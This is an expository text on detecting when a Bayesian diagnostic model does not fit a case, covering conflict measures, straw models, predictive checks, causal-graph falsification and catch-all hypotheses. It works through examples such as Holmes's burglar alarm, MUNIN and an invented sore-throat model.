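Their example is a burglar alarm. Mr Holmes's neighbour, Dr Watson, often calls him at his office to say that the alarm at Holmes's house is ringing. Small earthquakes have caused false alarms before, so Holmes installs a seismometer that he can read from the office. It shows 0 for no vibration, 1 for small vibrations from earthquakes or passing cars, and 2 for larger ones from major earthquakes or people walking about the house. One afternoon Watson calls about the alarm, and the seismometer reads 0.

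The network lists burglary and earthquake as causes of the alarm, and either should have shaken the seismometer. Ordinary updating doesn't reveal that neither cause fits. *Analyses in Bayesian Networks* (Kjærulff, 2005) works through a version of this example in which the probability of a burglary falls from 50% to 38%. That drop could pass for everyday uncertainty, but the surprise index is 3%.

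Jensen and colleagues reasoned that findings with a common cause should tend to occur together. If the model covers the case, the joint probability of the findings should then be higher than the product of their separate probabilities. They defined the conflict measure as

$$\text{conf}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \log_2 \frac{P(x_1)\times\cdots\times P(x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the findings. The top of the fraction is the probability the findings would have if they were unrelated, and the bottom is their probability under the model. A positive value is a sign of possible conflict. For the alarm and the seismometer the value is 4.5, so the two findings would be about 23 times as probable if they had nothing to do with each other.

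In Kjærulff's version, the alarm has a probability of 0.55 and a zero reading has a probability of 0.44, which multiply to 0.24. The network gives the two together a probability of only 0.012. The product is about 20 times this joint probability, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 4.3.

The measure also picks up the trouble in the sore-throat case, using the same invented rates as before.

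| The woman's findings so far | Probability of a cold | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and swollen glands | 10% | −1.0 |
| Negative swab added | 68% | 1.5 |
| Negative culture added | 98% | 1.7 |

The conflict rises with the program's confidence in the wrong answer. It is −0.4 for the man with the positive swab and one symptom, so the conflict measure, unlike recalibration, can rank her diagnosis below his.

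The conflict measure can also help locate a problem, because the total conflict in a set of findings is the sum of the conflict within each part and the conflict between the parts. The woman's fever and swollen glands agree with each other (−1.0), and so do her two negative tests (−0.3), but the symptoms conflict with the tests (3.0), which gives a total of 1.7. A doctor who saw this breakdown would know to look for something that causes fever and swollen glands without the bacterium. HUGIN computes these local values with almost no extra work, and the order in which the findings are entered doesn't affect the total.

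### When a rare listed cause explains the conflict

A conflict can also arise when the model includes the true cause but that cause is rare. Jensen and colleagues add a flood to Holmes's network, with a prior probability of one in a thousand. A flood can set off the alarm without shaking the seismometer. The conflict between the two findings is still 4.5, because floods are too rare to make the combination much more common.

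To check whether a hypothesis $H$ accounts for the conflict, one can treat it as another finding and recompute the measure:

$$\text{conf}(x_1,\dots,x_n,H) = \text{conf}(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \log_2\frac{P(H \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H)}$$

The last term measures how much the findings raise the probability of $H$. If it is larger than the original conflict, the total becomes negative, and $H$ can explain the conflict away. For the flood, the term is 5.6, which is more than the original conflict of 4.5. The program can run this check on every state of every variable, so nobody has to think of the flood beforehand.

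A value of 5.6 means that the findings make a flood nearly fifty times as probable, but this only raises its probability from 0.1% to about 5%. When Holmes then looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, the probability rises to 84%.

Looking out of the window matters because the check depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, not on how large they are. A cause whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would score 6.6 and "explain" the alarm even better than the flood does, yet it would still almost certainly be absent. The check provides a candidate to investigate. Laskey recommends the same kind of next step, finding something observable that is probable if the rare cause is present and improbable otherwise. She would also give such cases extra attention after the conflict has gone, since designers may have modelled rare conditions less carefully than common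 ones.

Neither listed cause passes the check for the woman with glandular fever. Her findings raise the probability of a cold from 80% to 98%, but this increase scores 0.3, which is less than the conflict of 1.7. The findings lower the probability of strep throat.

### A typing error in MUNIN

Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on part of MUNIN, a large Bayesian network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. That part covers a single muscle at the base of the thumb. They asked Steen Andreassen, who had built the model, for a complete set of normal findings, and expected no conflict.

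The conflict was 23.3, which means the findings were about ten million times as probable if they were unrelated as they were under the model. The local values traced the conflict to one place in the network, where two groups of findings clashed. When the researchers went back to Andreassen, he saw that he had given them 200 microvolts for an amplitude that should have been 540. With the correct number, the conflict fell to −1.5 and no local value was above zero.

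They then entered typical findings for moderate proximal myopathy, a muscle disease, and got large negative values, as expected for a disease the network covers. Finally, they combined a healthy patient's findings with the statement that he had the disease. The disease was compatible with a couple of the normal findings alone but conflicted with the whole set.

The typing error was accidental, which makes the first result more convincing than one from a staged test. But the trial involved only a few cases, and none of the patients had a disease missing from MUNIN. It also doesn't show how often real patients with listed diseases produce a positive value.

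However it is refined, the formula also cannot distinguish flawed data from a case the model does not cover. A patient whose amplitude really was 200 microvolts, because of a disease outside the network, would have produced the same 23.3. Jensen and colleagues state that, as far as the model goes, the two situations do not differ. They give the example of a program that monitors pregnancy from blood samples and lists only diseases relevant to pregnant women. If the blood comes from a man, one could say either that the sample is wrong or that the patient is outside the model.

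Andreassen could settle the matter because he knew which number he had meant to give. A clinician can instead repeat the measurement. If the odd value recurs, faulty data become less likely and a missing cause more likely, although a faulty instrument can give the same wrong value twice. MUNIN's designers had also added "other" states to the network for unknown causes, but these states bring their own difficulties.

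### From conflict to the probability that the model has failed

Jensen and colleagues left open how seriously to take a particular positive value. Laskey approached this by asking how probable it is that the model doesn't apply. Let $\varepsilon$ be that probability before anyone sees the findings $e$. The supplied model gives the findings a probability $P_M(e)$. When the model fails, they follow some other distribution $P_O$, which covers everything the designer left out. Bayes' rule then gives the model-failure probability after the findings, $\varepsilon^*$, in the form of odds:

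$$\frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times\frac{P_O(e)}{P_M(e)}$$

So the posterior odds of failure are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the findings under the alternative divided by their probability under the supplied model. The corrected abstention rule needs this $\varepsilon^*$. A model that is right for 99% of patients can still be useless for one of them. If her findings are a thousand times as probable under the alternative, the odds of failure rise from 1:99 to about 10:1.

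The difficulty is that nobody has $P_O$. To calculate it, a designer would have to build a detailed model of all the improbable situations that the supplied model leaves out, and avoiding that work was the reason for using the smaller model. Laskey therefore replaces the unknown alternative with a straw model, $P_S$. This is a crude model that is easy to compute and that nobody takes seriously as a description of the world. Its only job is to raise an alarm when it fits the findings better than the supplied model does. Her index of surprise is

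$$c_S = \log_2\frac{P_S(e)}{P_M(e)}$$

Comparing the causal model with a straw model that treats all the findings as unrelated gives the conflict measure, and makes its rationale clearer. The designer chose the findings because they depend on the causes, so each cause should produce a recognisable pattern. If the straw model fits the findings better, they probably don't match the pattern of any listed cause.

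A straw model is useful only if it rarely beats a correct model by a wide margin. Laskey proves that if the supplied model is correct, the probability that $c_S$ exceeds $K$ is below $2^{-K}$.

The proof takes one line. Let $A$ be the set of all possible findings for which the index exceeds $K$, so that $P_S(e) > 2^K P_M(e)$ for each of them, and let $\pi_K$ be the total probability of $A$ under the supplied model. Probabilities under the straw model can't add up to more than 1, so whenever $\pi_K$ is above zero,

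$$1 \;\ge\; \sum_{e\in A} P_S(e) \;>\; 2^K\sum_{e\in A} P_M(e) \;=\; 2^K\,\pi_K$$

and dividing by $2^K$ gives the result. For the burglar alarm, the bound says that a correct model would produce a conflict above 4.5 in fewer than 4.4% of cases. For MUNIN's 23.3, it is about one in ten million.

The theorem holds for any straw model the designer fixes before seeing the findings. Someone who has already seen them can always write a model that predicts exactly those findings, and it will fit far better than the supplied one. Trying many straw models on the same patient creates a milder version of this problem, since each adds a chance of a false alarm.

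### How much depends on the prior

The bound of 4.4% limits how often a correct model would give such a result. It is not the probability that Holmes's model is wrong, and calculating $\varepsilon^*$ also requires $\varepsilon$. Suppose the independence model stands in for $P_O$ and the designer thinks Holmes's model fails in 1% of cases. A conflict of 4.5 multiplies the odds of failure by $2^{4.5}$, or 22.6, raising them from 1/99 to 22.6/99, or 0.229, which gives an $\varepsilon^*$ of 18.6%.

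The next table repeats the calculation with other values of $\varepsilon$, for the burglar alarm and for the woman with glandular fever.

| Failure probability before the findings (ε) | ε* for the woman (conflict 1.7) | ε* for the alarm (conflict 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 18.6% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 26.3% | 71.5% |

A conflict of 4.5 can therefore mean that the model is almost certainly right or that it is probably wrong, depending on $\varepsilon$. For a diagnosis with a probability of 97% and an abstention cost of 0.1, the break-even point was 7.2%, so a conflict of 4.5 would justify abstaining if $\varepsilon$ were above about one in 290.

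Only a narrow range of $\varepsilon$ gives the right result for both throat patients. With $\varepsilon$ at 3%, the woman's $\varepsilon^*$ is 9.0%, above the abstention rule's limit of 7.8% for her diagnosis, so the program abstains. The man's $\varepsilon^*$ is 2.3%, below his limit of 2.9%, so the program diagnoses strep throat. Raising the threshold for everybody could not produce this outcome. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the program diagnoses the woman with a cold, and at 5% it abstains for both patients.

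In practice nobody has assessed $\varepsilon$. Laskey says that neither the alternative model nor its probability is assessed explicitly. Laskey assumes only that the expert considers failure unlikely, and "unlikely" could describe any row of the table.

The stand-in for $P_O$ adds a second uncertainty. Suppose glandular fever causes fever in 60% of patients and swollen glands in 80%, and each throat test is negative in 95% of them. The woman's findings then have a probability of 0.43 under glandular fever but only 0.024 under the independence model. If glandular fever accounted for every failure of the model, an $\varepsilon$ of 1% would give an $\varepsilon^*$ of 37%, compared with 3.1% in the table. The independence model was good enough to show that her case was odd, but it understated the odds of failure by a factor of 18. With a different unlisted disease, it could overstate them.

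### False alarms and missed failures

Flagging every case with a positive conflict can produce many false alarms, even when the model is correct. Laskey constructs a correct model with two findings, each of which can take three values, in which the conflict is positive 55% of the time. The conflict is never above 0.029, which means that the findings are at most 2% more probable under independence.

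If the model is correct, the average conflict is never positive. It equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the independence model from the supplied model, so it is further below zero when the findings depend more strongly on one another. In the sore-throat model the average is −0.6, but 26% of patients who have a cold or strep throat would still have a positive conflict, and 9.5% would have one at least as high as the woman's.

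Most of that 9.5% are patients whose swab and culture disagree. Those alarms are of some use, because one of the two tests must be wrong, but they would outnumber the alarms for unlisted diseases. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients have an unlisted disease and the alarm catches all of them. It would also sound for about 94 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in ten would be for an unlisted disease.

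The opposite failure is harder to fix, because the conflict measure cannot detect an unlisted disease that produces the same findings as a listed one. A patient with an unlisted virus who has no fever, no swollen glands and two negative tests has a conflict of −0.6, like anyone with an ordinary cold. The mistake is dangerous if the disease is serious but looks like a cold in its first days.

Before the woman with glandular fever is tested, her fever and swollen glands fit strep throat well, and the conflict is −1.0. The negative value shows only that the findings so far go together under the model. Someone who mistook it for a sign that the model was sound would have had a reason to trust the 90% for strep.

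An unlisted disease may stop resembling the listed ones as it progresses. Doctors sometimes define a new disease to explain a rare combination of symptoms, and a network without that disease may show no conflict until the illness is advanced enough to produce that combination. Adding the disease to the network then provides a rare cause that can explain the findings, like Holmes's flood. With glandular fever listed at a prior of 1% and the rates assumed above, the conflict in the woman's findings falls from 1.7 to 1.1. The findings raise the probability of glandular fever from 1% to 37%. This increase scores 5.2, more than enough to explain away the remaining conflict.

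### Choosing a better straw model

The independence model is one of many straw models, and a less crude one can find some problems that it misses. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (Kim and Valtorta, 2013; first published in 1995) describes a way to build a less crude model automatically. The designer labels the variables that represent diseases and the ones that represent findings. The program then removes all other variables, such as age and sex, and connects every disease directly to every finding. It takes the probabilities for this simpler network from the original one and treats the diseases as independent of one another.

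They illustrate it with an invented network for liver and breast cancer. The network links breast cancer to women and liver cancer to alcohol, and so mainly to men. A patient has a positive breast examination, a positive X-ray and diabetes, which in this network is a sign of liver cancer. The original network gives these findings a probability of 0.0388. If the findings were independent, their probability would be only 0.0227, so the conflict measure is negative and there is no alarm. The simplified network leaves out the patient's sex, so it no longer treats signs of the two cancers as an unlikely pair. It gives the findings a probability of 0.0551, and the index is positive.

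The alarm is weak, though, because the findings are only 1.4 times as probable under the straw model as under the network. That gives an index of 0.5, for which Laskey's theorem guarantees only that fewer than about 70% of ordinary cases would score higher. Kim and Valtorta caution that a positive index doesn't necessarily mean the network is bad. They also leave open when their straw model works better than the independence model, and call for tests on more realistic networks.

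It is also less suited to missing diseases than to mistaken assumptions about background factors, because it keeps the original list of diseases. The sore-throat model has no background variables to remove, so its simplified version would be identical to the original, and the index would be zero for every patient, including the woman. A designer who worries about missing diseases needs a straw model that doesn't tie the findings to the listed causes, such as the independence model. Laskey's general advice is to build the straw model around the ways the original model is likely to fail. She also suggests attaching explicit failure conditions to individual parts of the network.

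### Checking the output of another system

People can also use the conflict measure to check a program whose inner workings they can't inspect. *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) proposes using a separate Bayesian network to judge whether an AI system's output is acceptable in its current setting. Experts build this network and include facts about the setting that the AI system doesn't use.

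For this purpose a clash between two of the inputs is beside the point, so they changed the formula. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, give the new version, in which $o$ is the output, $i$ is all the inputs together and $c$ is the context (here not the cost of abstaining):

$$\text{IOconfl}(o, i \mid c) = \log\frac{P(o \mid c)\,P(i \mid c)}{P(o, i \mid c)}$$

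They also doubt that zero is the right threshold. A positive value means only that the inputs make the output less probable than before, and that output may still be the best answer available. Their alternative threshold is $\log(r\,P(o \mid c))$, where $r$ is the number of possible outputs. $P(o \mid c)$ cancels, so the rule flags an output whenever the network gives it a probability below $1/r$, given the inputs and the context. With four possible diagnoses, the cutoff is 25%.

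Onnes and colleagues tested the rules on CHILD, a network that medical experts at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London helped to build for preliminary diagnosis of heart disease in newborn babies, based on telephone reports. Their AI system was a version of the network that left out the context, which was the baby's age and whether it had lacked oxygen at birth. They checked the system's answer for each of 40 combinations of inputs in six contexts, making 240 cases. The original conflict measure with a threshold of zero flagged 28 cases. The new formula flagged 12 with the same threshold and 5 with the alternative one. Only one case was flagged by all three methods. The counts show how much the choice of measure and threshold matters, but the comparison was qualitative and does not show which choice is best.

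The new formula would be a poor detector of missing causes. Suppose an AI system diagnoses the woman with a cold, and the monitoring network is the two-cause model. The original measure, applied to her findings and the diagnosis together, gives 1.4 and raises an alarm. The new one gives −0.3, because her findings make a cold more probable. Her case is suspicious because her symptoms conflict with her test results, and the new formula does not measure conflicts between inputs.

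## Can many cases show that the causal model is wrong?

Under the sore-throat model, about 7 patients in 1,000 should have a fever, swollen glands and two negative tests. One such patient is only weak evidence against the model. But if a clinic checks 1,000 records and finds 20 of them, that is strong evidence against it, because if the model were correct, 20 or more would turn up in only about one in 12,000 such samples.

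The clinic can also use the count to estimate the model-failure probability ε*, which it could not do from a single case, so nobody has to guess ε in advance. Colds and strep infections account for about 7 of the 20 patients, so the other 13 probably have something else. If the model's rates for the listed causes are right, ε* for a patient with these findings is about 63%. This is well above the abstention rule's limit of 7.8% for the woman with glandular fever, so the program should abstain.

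### Comparing real data with simulated data

Box (1982) divides statistical inference into estimation and criticism. In his view, Bayes' rule completely solves estimation but cannot handle the most essential part of criticism, because it takes the model as given. His earlier paper, *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), uses the model's predictions for criticism and the posterior for estimation.

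Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, develop the posterior predictive check, which *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) describes as the most commonly used kind. The analyst first fits the model to the real data $y$, which gives a posterior distribution over parameters such as the rate of fever in colds. She draws one set of parameter values from that distribution and uses it to simulate a dataset $y^{\text{rep}}$ of the same size. After repeating this many times, she computes some feature $T$ of every dataset, such as a count or a maximum, and finds how often the simulated value is at least as large as the real one:

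$$p = P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big)$$

A value close to 0 or 1 means that the real data would be unusual if the fitted model were right.

In one of their examples, an analyst treats 100 measurements as draws from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The measurements average 5.1, and the largest is 8.1, which might be an outlier. The largest value exceeded 8.1 in 149 of 1,000 simulated datasets, so $p$ is 15% and the 8.1 is little cause for concern. Box's version draws the parameters from the prior instead. If the prior allows any mean between −100,000 and 100,000, nearly all the simulated datasets contain numbers much further from zero, and the same measurements look bizarre. Box's version therefore also tests the prior, which is useful only if the designer meant the prior seriously.

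A predictive check can reveal a missing category. Gelman and colleagues analysed 93 infants whom psychologists had scored for movement, crying and fear. A model that put all the infants in one group, with the three scores unrelated, gave p-values of 2.4% and 5.8% on two measures of misfit. A model with two hidden groups, roughly inhibited and uninhibited children, gave p-values of 93% and 74%. They caution that this result shows only that the two-group model could plausibly have produced this much misfit, not whether the model is correct.

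### Choosing what to compare

A poor choice of feature can hide a serious fault. Suppose 3% of the clinic's patients have glandular fever and the invented rates from before still apply. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients we would expect to have each feature.

| Feature | Expected if the model is right | Standard deviation | Expected with 3% glandular fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative swab | 770 | 13.3 | 775 |
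| Swollen glands | 200 | 12.6 | 218 |
| Conflict at least as high as the woman's | 95 | 9.3 | 106 |
| Fever, swollen glands, both tests negative | 7.4 | 2.7 | 20.2 |

An analyst who counted negative swabs would not notice the problem. The combination in the last row exposes it, but she has to choose that combination before seeing the data, as with a straw model. The figure of 1 in 12,000 is fair if the woman's visit prompted the search and her own record was not among the 1,000.

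The analyst can count high-conflict patients without suspecting any particular combination of findings, but the clinic would need nearly 6,000 patients before the expected excess reached three standard deviations. With only four findings, the analyst could instead compare the counts for all 16 combinations at once. Like the surprise index, this comparison becomes impractical with many more findings.

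### Using the same data twice

The designer of the sore-throat model supplied its rates in advance. If the program instead estimates them from the same records that the analyst later checks, the check becomes too lenient. In the extreme case, the program estimates each disease's fever rate from the records, and the analyst then chooses the total number of fevers as her feature. The fitted model will predict about as many fevers as the records contain, whatever the patients had, so it can't fail the check. The effect is weaker for other features, but a correct model may still get a p-value below 5% in fewer than 5% of datasets, and the check is more likely to miss a wrong model.

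One remedy is to fit the model to some of the data and check it on the rest. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) proposes this to avoid the "double use of the data". *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) shows that, in large samples and under certain conditions, the p-values from such checks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the model is right, so a 5% threshold gives false alarms 5% of the time.

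An unlisted disease can distort the fit even when the analyst fits the model to half the records and tests it on the other half. Suppose staff record every glandular fever patient as a cold. The fitted rates of fever and swollen glands in colds then rise to about 12% and 13%, and the model predicts 11 patients with the woman's findings instead of 7. The probability of finding 20 rises from 1 in 12,000 to about 1%. With the records split, the analyst would expect to find about 10 such patients in the test half, where the model predicts 5.5. The p-value is about 5%, so the evidence against the model, which was strong under the original rates, is now borderline.

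### Independences implied by a causal graph

Even without any probabilities, a causal graph can have testable implications. Take a chain of three variables for children at a clinic, in which contact with strep at home ($A$) can cause a strep infection ($B$), which can cause fever ($C$). The graph has no direct arrow from contact to fever, so the joint probability is

$$P(a,b,c) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid b)$$

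Dividing both sides by $P(a,b) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a)$ gives

$$P(c \mid a,b) = P(c \mid b)$$

Infected children should therefore have fever equally often whether or not they had contact at home. Statisticians say that $A$ and $C$ are conditionally independent given $B$.

An unlisted common cause of infection and fever can break this pattern. Suppose half the children attend a nursery, where they can catch both strep and other illnesses that cause fever. Half are also exposed to strep at home, independently of whether they attend the nursery. The probability of infection is 10% with neither exposure, 50% with one and 90% with both. An infected child has a 90% chance of fever if they attend the nursery and a 50% chance if they don't.

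An infected child with no contact at home probably caught strep at the nursery. By Bayes' rule, 83% of such children attend the nursery, compared with 64% of infected children who had contact at home. The two groups' fever rates are therefore 83% and 76%, but they would be equal if the chain were correct. This difference can't be seen in a single child, and it takes roughly 560 infected children for it to reach two standard errors.

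Glandular fever has the same effect on the sore-throat model, which treats fever and swollen glands as independent among patients without strep. If 3% of all patients have glandular fever, the two symptoms will occur together in patients without strep about 1.8 times as often as they would if they were independent.

### Is the graph better than a random one?

A large graph can imply thousands of independences, and some will fail a statistical test even if the graph is right. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, point out that nobody knows how many failures to expect, because no general test of conditional independence keeps to its stated false-alarm rate for every kind of data. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) gives a guarantee for samples of any size, but only if the test's shuffling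 leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged.

Eulig and colleagues compare the supplied graph with random graphs, which they make by keeping its arrows and shuffling the variable names. For each graph, they count the implied independences that the data violate. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the supplied graph. If the p-value is above a chosen level, such as 5%, the supplied graph is not significantly better than a random one, and they call it falsified.

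Before doing this, they check that the graph's independences are distinctive enough to test. The three-variable chain fails that check because two of the six ways to assign the names put infection in the middle and imply the same independence. A third of the shuffled graphs would therefore always do exactly as well as the original.

They tried the test on three real datasets with graphs that experts had agreed on or that engineers could derive from the system's design.

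| Data | Variables | Observations | Independences violated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 853 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 398 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Services in a cloud application | 39 | 432 | 22% | 0.00 |

All three graphs violated more than the 5% of independences expected by chance, so a simple count would have rejected them. All three also did significantly better than random. The researchers then simulated experts who knew only some of the variables' connections or who added, removed and reversed arrows. On the real datasets, the test falsified the graphs of experts who knew the connections among at most 80% of the variables. In simulations with 10 to 30 variables, it never falsified the true graph at the 1% level in the main experiments, and it falsified the graphs of experts who knew the connections among at most 60% of the variables.

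Beating random graphs is weak evidence that a diagnostic model is right. The car graph passed even though half its independences were violated, and a graph that is right except for one missing common cause could easily pass too. The simulated experts made mistakes about the links between known variables, so these results don't show how well the test detects a variable that everyone left out. The test can also reject a good graph when data are scarce, because it treats failure to beat random graphs as falsification. It rejected some true graphs of ten variables when there were only ten observations.

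### Splitting the evidence about one quantity

When a model combines several data sources, an analyst can look for a fault by estimating the same quantity in two ways. Presanis and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, make two copies of one variable in the graph. They estimate one copy from part of the evidence and the other from the rest, then repeatedly draw a value from each posterior and record the difference. If the two sources agree, the differences should fall on both sides of zero. The conflict p-value is twice the share of differences on the side with fewer of them, so if only 1% are above zero, it is 2%. A low value means that the sources disagree.

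They applied this to an existing model that combines 12 studies of HIV among women at prenatal clinics. The model divides the women into those born in sub-Saharan Africa, those who inject drugs and everyone else. One study found that 12 of 882 women injected drugs, and another found HIV in 10 of 473 women who injected drugs. Both results conflicted with the rest of the evidence.

One source of the conflict can be found in the published counts. Multiplying the two rates, 1.36% and 2.11%, implies that infected drug users make up 0.029% of all women. Other studies imply that infected women born outside sub-Saharan Africa make up 0.049% of all women, so drug users should be about 59% of that group. The model assumes that every infected drug user has a type of the virus called serotype B, and that the rest of the group has it as often as infected women born in sub-Saharan Africa do, which is 12%.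 Serotype B should therefore account for 59% + (41% × 12%), or 64%, of infections in the group, but the study that measured this share found 16% (5 of 31).

The disagreement does not show which part is wrong. One of the two studies of drug users could be unrepresentative, or one of the assumptions about serotype B could be false. Presanis and colleagues use a conflict to find where further work is needed, after which an analyst might exclude a source, allow for bias in it or extend the model.

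An analysis of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England shows why a good overall fit is not enough to show that a model is right. The model fitted the data only with an implausibly low estimate of the share of infections that cause symptoms. Splitting the evidence revealed signs of conflict in the children's age groups. It revealed none in adults, but the blood-survey estimates for adults were so uncertain that almost any figure would have been compatible with them.

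Checking every variable makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Presanis and colleagues suggest limiting the expected share of false alarms among the reported conflicts. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) extends the method to systematic searches of a whole graph.

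### When more records would not help

Some errors in a causal model cannot be detected from observational data, however many cases there are. The graphs $A \to B \to C$, $C \to B \to A$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$ all imply that $A$ and $C$ are independent given $B$, so data that fit one of them will fit all three.

A missing common cause can also go unnoticed. If crowded housing increased both contact at home and infection but had no separate effect on fever, contact and fever would still be independent among infected children. Other graphs imply no independence that data could test. Adding an arrow from contact to fever links every pair of variables, and any distribution satisfies $P(a,b,c) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid a,b)$.

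Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) makes this point about digital twins, computer simulations of particular real systems. Without further assumptions, data can't verify that a twin correctly predicts the effects of interventions, but they can show that its predictions are wrong by contradicting something that would have to be true if they were right.

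An intervention can distinguish between graphs that fit ordinary records equally well. If experimenters set $B$ at random, only $C$ will change under $A \to B \to C$, only $A$ will change under $C \to B \to A$, and both will change if $B$ is their common cause.

Data from several environments can help even if nobody intervenes. Under the sore-throat model, a cold should cause fever in 10% of patients in every town, even if colds are more common in some towns. If 10% of the patients in one town had glandular fever and staff recorded them all as colds, the apparent fever rate in colds there would be 16%. The difference would show that something was wrong, although a change in how nurses took temperatures might explain it too.

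One unusual event can sometimes show that a causal graph is wrong, if there are plenty of ordinary records to compare it with. In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) consider faults that start at a known place, such as one service in a cloud system. If the graph is right, every other variable should still behave normally given its direct causes. For each of these variables, they compute the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. If two variables have probabilities of 2% and 3%, Fisher's method for combining independent p-values gives 0.0006 × (1 − ln 0.0006), or about 0.5%, and the analyst can reject the graph.

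This method tests whether a graph is correct, whereas Eulig and colleagues tested whether a graph was better than random. But the method requires good estimates of how each variable normally depends on its causes, which are hard to get when there are many causes. The analyst also must not test the graph on an event chosen because it was strange.

### If every model is false

A common objection to these checks is that every model is false, so with enough data a test will reject any of them. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) quotes Berkson's version from 1938. He argued that a test will reject a normal curve fitted to some 200,000 real observations, and that a test whose result is known in advance is not a test.

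Lindsay and Liu's own examples support him. The blood pressures of 1,239 women followed a normal curve closely except at the extremes, but a standard test rejected the curve with a p-value of 0.0016. For the heights of 2,603 women, the same test did not reject the normal curve until Lindsay and Liu rounded the heights to whole centimetres.

Lindsay and Liu propose reporting the sample size at which a test would reject the model half the time. For the blood pressures, this size was 315, and with samples of 100 the test would have rejected the curve only 13% of the time. This size measures how far the model is from the truth without depending on how much data someone collected. It still depends on the test, so they recommend one that is sensitive to important failures and insensitive to trivial ones. Box (1976) had similarly advised against worrying about a model's small errors when there are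 large ones.

Whether a poor fit matters depends on how people will use the model. Gelman and colleagues describe models that fitted the sample total badly and gave poor estimates of the population total, but could give excellent estimates of the population median. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) therefore checks the quantity that the analyst wants to calculate.

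For a diagnostic program, the important errors are those that would change a diagnosis or a decision to abstain. Suppose swollen glands occur in 10.3% of colds, not the 10% in the model. With a million records, 800,000 of them colds, the difference would be about nine standard deviations, so any reasonable test would reject the model. Correcting the figure would still leave the woman's probability of a cold at 98%. The 20 patients in 1,000 records are statistically weaker evidence against the model, but they change the decision for everyone with that combination of findings.

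Gelman and colleagues argue, against some other statisticians, that an analyst can reject a model without having a better one to replace it. They compare the analyst to a shopper who can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one available. Similarly, the clinic can stop diagnosing colds in patients with these findings before anyone knows what the other 13 have.

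## Does adding "some other cause" to the list solve the problem?

The clinic that found 13 unexplained patients could add a catch-all to the program's list, a third entry for "some other cause".

Adding a catch-all such as "some other cause" justifies making the probabilities sum to one. In a 1962 discussion, available online as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard argued that the probabilities of hypotheses sum to one only if someone has listed every hypothesis that might explain the data, and that nobody can ever do this. The list "a cold, strep throat or something else" avoids his objection because it covers every patient by definition.

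But Bayes' rule then needs a prior for "something else", which is hard to estimate, and the probability of the findings if "something else" is the cause, which may be impossible to estimate.

### What does "something else" predict?

Suppose the designer gives the catch-all a prior of 5% and leaves colds four times as common as strep throat. Under the original model, the four findings of the woman with glandular fever have a probability of 0.0074. If $x$ is their probability under "something else", then

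$$P(\text{something else} \mid e) = \frac{0.05\,x}{0.05\,x + 0.95 \times 0.0074}$$

If all the patients with something else had glandular fever, $x$ would be 0.43 at the rates assumed earlier, and the catch-all's posterior probability would be 75%. If nearly all of them had a virus that rarely causes fever or swollen glands, $x$ might be 0.001 and the posterior 0.7%. The program should abstain in the first case and could diagnose a cold in the second.

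A designer might try to be neutral by giving each of the 16 possible combinations of findings the same probability, $x = 1/16$. The catch-all's posterior is then 31%. If the clinic's form divides "no fever" into "normal" and "below normal", there are 24 combinations, so $x$ falls to 1/24 and the posterior falls to 23%, although nothing about the woman or the listed diseases has changed. A straw model can also stand in for $x$, but only to raise an alarm.

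In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon explains why better data would not let us work out how probable the evidence is under "some other cause". This catch-all is equivalent to "one of all the hypotheses we are not taking seriously", including hypotheses nobody has thought of yet. Some of them would make the evidence certain, but we cannot infer from this how probable it is under the whole collection. To do that, we would have to guess the future history of science.

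The designers of MUNIN, a network for nerve and muscle disorders, added "other" states to it. Jensen and colleagues illustrate the method with Holmes's burglar alarm. An extra variable could cover other triggers, such as lightning, floods and baseballs breaking windows, and the burglary variable could have an extra state for a visitor who forgot the code. Jensen and colleagues report that MUNIN's designers considered the method fairly successful, but also describe three problems with it.

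The designers had no way to know what probabilities to give an "other" state, so they fed the network conflicting data and adjusted the tables until the probability of "other" rose when they thought it should. That probability was therefore closer to a warning signal than to an estimate of the share of patients with an unknown disease. Tuning also depends on which examples of conflict the designers think of.

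Each "other" state also concerns only one place in the network, while a conflict may involve findings spread across all of it. Slightly raised probabilities for several "other" states don't give an overall judgement about the patient, and combining them required a drastic extension of the network.

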